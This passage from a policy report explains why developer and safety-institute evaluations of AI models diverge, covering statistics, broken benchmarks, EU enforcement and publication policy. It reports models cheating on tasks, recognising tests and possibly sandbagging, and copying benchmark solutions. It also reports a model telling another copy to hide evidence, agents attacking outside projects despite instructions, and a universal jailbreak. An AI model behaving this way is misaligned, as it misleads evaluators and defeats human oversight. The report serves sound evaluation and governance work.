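| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three treatments have faults. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

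More runs of the same kind would not settle how to score cheating. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and repeating the tasks on which Sol cheated. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a developer and an institute using different prompts could get different results even if they scored cheating the same way.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so its conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's own results. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

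A simpler difference in scoring is the number of attempts that count. Epoch's review of hacking benchmarks found that AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI counts a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each puzzle on a given attempt would score 30% under AISI's rule and about 99% under OpenAI's, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI's rule better matches an attacker who can retry without being noticed, while AISI's better matches one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

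### Chance

Once the investigator has allowed for these differences, the next step is to calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce. For two separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between the scores is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is each side's success rate and *n* its number of tasks. For 22% of 200 and 31% of 100, this comes to about 5.5 percentage points. The gap of nine points is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same on both sides, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten.

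With 1,000 tasks on each side and the same two rates, the standard error of the gap would be just under two points, and the gap would be about 4.6 times that. Chance would produce a gap that large fewer than once in 100,000 comparisons, so the investigator would have to look for a cause other than chance.

However, the smaller test does not show that the two sides agree. Its 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +20 points, so the institute's tasks might produce a success rate as much as 20 points higher. A developer that dismissed the gap as "not significant" would be ignoring that possibility.

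If both sides used the same tasks, the investigator should compare the results task by task, which can reveal more than the totals. Suppose each side ran the same 100 tasks once, and the developer's run solved 22 while the institute's solved 31. Those totals alone would leave open whether the difference was due to chance. But if the institute's run solved 12 tasks that the developer's missed, and missed three that the developer's solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

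Repeated attempts can mislead people who do this calculation. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give a good estimate of how the model does on those tasks, but they provide much less information about how it would do on new tasks than one attempt at each of 1,000 different tasks.

In AISI's tests on "The Last Ones", one checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally able, nine successes scattered at random over 20 attempts would divide at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37), according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts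 with each checkpoint.

The newer checkpoint probably was better, but the evidence for that is its success on "Cooling Tower" and Epoch's comparison across other benchmarks. Measuring how far each of the ten attempts progressed also gives more information than counting successes. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the best models. The difference between one and six successes in ten attempts narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.06). The average number of steps completed, 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the best American models, gives a fuller picture of the gap.

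### Contaminated and broken tasks

A gap too large to be due to chance may come from the tasks themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the set was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too.

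OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how the audit worked. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate could be too low because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

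The faults push scores both up and down. Some tests reject correct programs because they require a detail missing from the instructions, while others are so weak that an incomplete program passes. Some instructions lead the model towards the wrong behaviour. An independent audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* covered the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's result, since tasks that accept bad answers are broken but still solvable.

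The scores themselves gave reason to doubt the benchmark. The best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, and a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the set. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in only 9.4% of the set, so the model probably also passed some tasks that demanded unstated details or had misleading instructions. It might have guessed what the tests required, but it might also have remembered or found the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

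Broken tasks produce a gap when only one side has repaired or removed them. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 731 tasks, or 55%. An institute that removes the 200 tasks OpenAI's process judged broken, 30 of which the model had passed, would report 370 out of 531, or 70%, from the same answers.

If a developer removes faulty tasks after checking only the ones its model failed, it will find real faults, but the remaining score will be too high because nobody has checked whether the tasks the model passed were faulty too. Reviewers should decide whether a task is sound before they learn how the model did on it.

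### A model that recognises the test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might then follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task. If one side's test looks more artificial than the other's, the results can differ even when the tasks, harness and scoring appear equivalent.

Evaluators keep finding signs that models recognise tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, cautioned that a DeepSeek model it tested in October might behave differently in normal use because it often appeared to recognise the evaluation (Geo.tv, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). AISI had the same difficulty with Astra and its simulated attacks on software projects. None of these observations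 shows how much the recognition changed the results.

Comparing transcripts in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is an easy first check, but it gives weak evidence because the model may grow suspicious mainly on the strangest tasks, and may recognise a test without writing that down. For better evidence, the institute can run an experiment with two versions of each scenario, one with obvious clues, such as an invented company name or an empty email archive, and one without, assigned to runs at random. If the model breaks a rule in 4% of 500 runs with the clues and 9% of 500 runs without them, the difference is more than three standard errors, so the clues almost certainly affected its behaviour. If the rates are the same, the model may have ignored the clues, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

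Because of that last possibility, an investigator should leave this cause until the end. It can explain almost any gap, and no ordinary test can rule it out, so an investigator who starts with it may miss a length limit or a different checkpoint. Even METR's relatively reassuring view of Sol depended on what the model did openly. OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, finding out whether such a model has improved or is hiding its faults requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

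### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and rated it lower than the developer did. DeepSeek's technical report put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI published enough of its method for an outsider to work through most of the possible causes of the difference.

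A difference in model version is unlikely to explain the gap, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights and CAISI ran them on computers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its set-up for errors, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But those questions do not require the model to use tools over many steps, so the check could not reveal a fault in the agent that CAISI used for the programming and hacking tests.

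The tasks clearly differed. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and fixed the list before it saw the results. Some of its scores were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
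| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | No score |

The DeepSeek model scored about as well as Opus in mathematics and science but worse on the benchmarks in the last three rows, which DeepSeek's report did not include. Both sets of scores can therefore be accurate, and the disagreement is largely about which tests represent a model's ability.

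The way CAISI combined the scores also affects the size of Opus's lead. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, which is one of several reasonable choices. This made the single hacking benchmark count as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. Opus leads by about five points in a plain average of the nine scores, and by almost eight when each field has equal weight. CAISI used a more elaborate statistical model than either average, but its choice of weights would also widen the lead there.

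The agent and token budget could explain part of the gap. CAISI ran all the models with the same simple agent and limited each to 1 million weighted tokens on the hacking tasks and PortBench. This setup is fair in one sense, but the agent may suit some models better than others, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent and budgets. It could test this explanation by giving V4 Pro a larger budget and an agent that DeepSeek recommends.

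On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 999, each with a margin of error of about 28 points. The 199-point gap means that Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task. The gap is roughly ten standard errors, so chance cannot explain much of it. But the margins do not account for the choice of benchmarks, which is the main point in dispute.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro may also have been trained on more of the public tests. Its score was 30 points lower on PortBench, the unpublished programming benchmark, than on the public one, while Opus's was 19 points lower. However, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points, so the pattern is not unique to DeepSeek and may only mean that PortBench is harder for weaker models. New mathematics questions of equal difficulty would be a better test, because V4 Pro did best in mathematics.

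CAISI's own interests may also matter, since it is an American agency ranking a Chinese competitor. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda, noting that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries' models while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Some evidence counts against a simple bias. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both cost and performance, but this time it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

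### Which score counts

A lower independent score does not refute a higher one as evidence of what a model can do. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness, but it did solve the games behind its 99.9% in another. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that harness, budget and prompt. In the hacking example, the institute's 31% is therefore a better estimate of what the model can do than the developer's 22%, even if the developer repeats its test and gets 22% again.

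The higher score must be valid. An institute can overturn it by showing that the model cheated, had seen the answers, or benefited from a lenient grader. The quickest way to check is to read the transcripts of the successes that only one side obtained. If nine tasks account for the gap and the model solved them all legitimately, the higher score stands, however often the other side's attempts failed. Those tasks should not count if the model found the flags in a file left in the test environment.

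The rule is different for a claim about how often something happens. A developer that promises customers a 60% success rate under stated conditions is wrong if careful tests under those conditions give 40%. The same rule applies to tests of how a model tends to behave. AISI and OpenAI got opposite rankings of Astra and its predecessor in two kinds of attack, but neither result disproves the other, because each describes the models' behaviour in its own setting.

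When two tests of a safeguard disagree, the lower score counts, because the testers are trying to defeat the safeguard. If a filter blocks 99% of its builders' attacks but only 90% of an institute's, the 90% counts. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks on software. That finding would stand even if its developer, Moonshot AI, had recorded thousands of refusals in its own tests.

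A successful attack is valid only if the filter it defeats is the one that protects the public version and the answer that gets through is dangerous, not just a confident list of wrong instructions. The institute should also record how much work the attack took, since a method that needs 200 hours of expert effort is a smaller risk than one a beginner can copy from a website. If the developer repairs the filter, the institute's result still holds for the old version, but someone has to attack the new one to find out whether the repair worked.

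## What happens when a developer's result cannot be reproduced

A developer and an institute may still disagree about a model after working through every technical cause of the gap between their results. In Britain and the United States, the developer then decides whether to release the model. The institute can raise its concerns with the company, advise ministers and publish as far as its agreement allows. There is no public procedure for settling the dispute, so the company has no deadline for replying, neither side can appeal, and no rule governs release in the meantime.

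### What institutes' findings have led to

The best-documented outcome is that the developer fixes the problem. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The public therefore has no measurement from AISI of whether the update worked.

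AISI's finding on supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra informed the public but did not stop the release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks in AISI's tests, compared with 29.2% for Astra. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour, but that users may also need sandboxing and monitoring. The system card did not mention that AISI's finding conflicted with OpenAI's own ranking of its models.

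No public case shows an institute's finding delaying a release. The closest case is the American export restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a retelling of a Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, says that the authorities had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic then took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. If so, a government acted on a safety finding, but it used export controls, which are separate from CAISI's voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic.

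Britain may eventually legislate, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that a law would have to specify whether tests cover only the model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Otherwise, a developer could respond to an agent's bad result by saying that the model alone had passed.

### The EU route

EU law provides a sequence of steps for such disputes. The table draws these steps from the AI Act and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings.

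| Step | Condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The Commission needs it to assess compliance | Yes, since August |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk; it must consult the AI Board first | None |
| Request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |
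| Request mitigation of a risk (Article 93) | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Order interim measures (Implementing Regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a prima facie infringement | None |

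If officials cannot reproduce a result from the documents they have, they have a good argument that the information is insufficient and that they should evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. That access can extend to the model's weights, its source code and everything the company's employees can use.

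The Implementing Regulation also removes some practical obstacles. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that a slow server does not leave a test unfinished. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal the tests. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's business with Anthropic would therefore count against Faculty.

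The wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* is odd in two ways. First, it requires a completed evaluation before mitigation but not before withdrawal, which is harsher. The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before withdrawing a model, because the company could challenge the decision in court. Second, the provision on compliance steps covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54 (mainly documentation and having a representative in the EU) but not Article 55, which requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk. If a company tested such a model badly, the Commission would have to use one of the other measures or a fine.

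A settlement is more likely than a withdrawal. During the structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information.

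Interim measures are the quickest way to keep a disputed model off the market. But a failed reproduction does not by itself show an infringement, since a company can follow every rule and still get a wrong result. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had refused to supply the evidence.

By early December 2026, no Article 93 measure against a general-purpose AI provider had become public. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Some covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

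The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, on the French site KultureGeek, reports that the Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

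These cases concern security incidents, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would handle a test result it could not reproduce. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Until the EU has that capacity, the AI Office will rarely discover that a result is wrong.

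### Contradicted, withheld or impossible to repeat

"Could not be reproduced" can describe three situations, and an institute should say which one it means:

- **Contradicted:** the institute ran a valid test and got a result that conflicts with the developer's claim.
- **Withheld:** the evidence exists, but the developer will not provide it.
- **Impossible to repeat:** the developer has retired the model, the tasks are no longer available, or the institute cannot afford the computing.

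An example shows how differently these situations should affect an institute's opinion. A developer claims that its model is below a capability threshold, and the institute initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. The middle columns of the table give invented estimates of how often each situation would arise.

| What happens | How often, if the claim is wrong | How often, if the claim is right | New chance that the claim is wrong |
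|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's test contradicts the claim | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| The developer withholds the transcripts | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Nobody can repeat the test | 15% | 15% | 20% |

In the first row, for instance, 16% of claims are wrong and contradicted (20% × 80%), and 8% are right but contradicted (80% × 10%). Two-thirds of contradicted claims are therefore wrong.

Withholding is weaker evidence because honest companies also have trade secrets. Its weight depends on who decided to withhold. If a government ordered every new model kept from foreign testers, companies with sound and unsound claims would withhold equally often, and the institute's estimate should stay at 20%. The case of Claude Mythos 5.1 is ambiguous because it remains unclear who made the decision.

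When nobody can repeat a test, the institute has learned nothing new about the model, but it may already have had reason to worry. In its last completed test, AISI had defeated all of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The later updates might have worked, and the configuration issue is not evidence that they failed. AISI could reasonably have believed that OpenAI had tried to repair the fault, and AISI could still have declined to count the safeguards as effective.

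A developer can also avoid having to refuse the institute's request for a model by retiring the model after the request, which makes it impossible to fulfil. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the developer to keep the tested version, tasks and settings for, say, six months after release.

### What to do in the meantime

While the dispute continues, the institute can advise holding the release on the assumption that the result that indicates more danger is correct. It can accept the developer's result with conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers and tightening its filters. Or it can commission a third measurement. The best option depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong and how bad each mistake would be.

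In the example, holding back a model that is in fact below the threshold costs £50 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Releasing one that is above it causes £150 million of expected harm. Conditions cost £10 million whatever the truth, and cut the harm from a wrong claim to £30 million. If *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, the expected costs in millions of pounds are:

- unrestricted release: 150*p*
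- release with conditions: 10 + 30*p*
- hold: 50(1 − *p*)

If the institute could choose only between an unrestricted release and a hold, it should prefer the hold once *p* exceeded 25%, where both cost £37.5 million. A release with conditions becomes cheaper than an unrestricted release when *p* is about 8% and remains cheaper than a hold until *p* reaches 50%.

| Situation | *p* | Unrestricted release | Conditions | Hold |
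|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to repeat | 20% | £30m | **£16m** | £40m |
| Withheld | 33% | £50m | **£20m** | £33m |
| Contradicted | 67% | £100m | £30m | **£17m** |

These answers are sensitive to the estimate of harm, which is the hardest number to defend. If a wrong release would cause £1.5 billion of harm and conditions would still remove 80% of it, a hold becomes the cheapest choice at about 11%. The institute would then advise holding the model in all three situations.

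The estimate should also be higher when a release is irreversible, as it is for an open-weight model.

A third measurement is worth paying for if it could change the decision. In the withheld case, suppose that another laboratory can test the model as accurately as the institute. Its result has a one-in-three chance of contradicting the developer's, which would raise *p* to 80% and make a hold the best choice, at an expected cost of £10 million. Otherwise, *p* would fall to 10% and conditions would be the best choice, at an expected cost of £13 million. The average expected cost is £12 million with the test and £20 million without it, so the test is worthwhile if its price and any losses from the delay total less than £8 million. A test that uses the institute's software and tasks would be worth less, because it may repeat the institute's errors.

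The calculation also shows why a company and an institute can look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about a release. If the company would bear all the cost of delay but only £15 million of the £150 million harm, its threshold for preferring a hold to an unrestricted release would be about 77%, not 25%. Under a voluntary agreement, the company's threshold determines the decision.

### Objections to a cautious default

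Developers can fairly object that holding every disputed release would cause constant delay. Suppose a company makes ten separate claims about a new model, all of them correct, and the institute's tests have a 10% chance of wrongly contradicting each one. About 65% of such releases would then face at least one false alarm. The institute can reduce this by requiring a second, independent test before it advises a hold. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the rate falls to about 10%. The second test will also miss some real problems, so conditions should apply until it is finished. The institute should also set an end date for any hold, or a short one could continue because nobody has time to resolve the dispute.

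A cautious default can also encourage companies to withhold data, and the worked example has this fault. A company that expects the institute to contradict its result would face a hold if it cooperated but only conditions if it withheld its transcripts. The institute can remove the advantage of withholding by announcing in advance that it will treat a refusal as severely as a contradiction until the company provides the evidence. Honest companies with secrets to protect would need another way to comply, such as letting the institute's staff read the transcripts on company premises.

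This reply is much weaker in Britain than in the EU. A company that dislikes AISI's rule can stop giving AISI its models, whereas a provider that refuses a request under Article 91 risks a fine. AISI might therefore have to accept a looser rule to keep its access.

Because test results are noisy, an institute might also treat an ordinary random difference as proof that the developer was wrong. It can avoid this by agreeing with the developer beforehand on how large a gap counts as a contradiction and how many runs each side will do. But the developer should not use noise to dismiss a success the institute has checked.

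### Who should publish the disagreement

When an institute cannot reproduce a developer's result, it should publish that finding with the developer's reply. The developer has an incentive to understate the dispute or leave it out of the system card. The institute has interests too, especially when its own test may have been at fault, so readers need both accounts.

The July 2026 incident at AISI provides a partial precedent. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project, and Anthropic did its own analysis independently. AISI might have preferred to blame the model and Anthropic to blame the test, so any point they agree on is more believable. A joint statement would have made independent agreement harder to identify, because such statements usually contain only what both sides will accept.

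Most disagreements can be described without revealing anything dangerous. In its account of GPT-5.5, AISI reported that one method had defeated the safeguards and that the repair remained unverified. It also described which requests the method worked on and how long it took to develop. None of this would help someone repeat the attack. For the invented biology test, an institute could withhold the questions and write that the developer reported 41%, that the institute's own test produced 61%, and that it therefore does not accept the claim that the model is below the threshold.

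A useful notice would contain:

- the developer's claim, in its own words, and the exact model version
- whether the institute contradicted the claim, could not get the evidence or could not repeat the test
- the size of the disagreement and its effect on the capability determination
- what the institute has left out, and whether the reason is danger, commercial secrecy or national security
- the developer's reply, and the date of the next test or decision

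Under the EU's procedure for handling secrets, the Commission can require a company to give a concise, non-confidential description of each piece of information it redacts. If the Commission thinks that information claimed as secret can be disclosed, it tells the company, which has one week to object. An institute could copy both rules in its voluntary agreements. The company could then challenge particular facts as confidential but could not block publication of the conclusion.

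Deciding when to publish is harder when a safeguard has failed, because announcing a jailbreak may prompt others to look for it before the company repairs the fault. The institute could tell the company at once and publish after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. If the model is already on sale, the institute could immediately say publicly that it does not accept the developer's claim about the safeguards and give the details later.

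An institute whose agreement forbids even this much can still tell ministers, and it can refuse to let the developer cite the institute's testing in the system card. Readers who see a government test mentioned there may assume the government agreed with the result.
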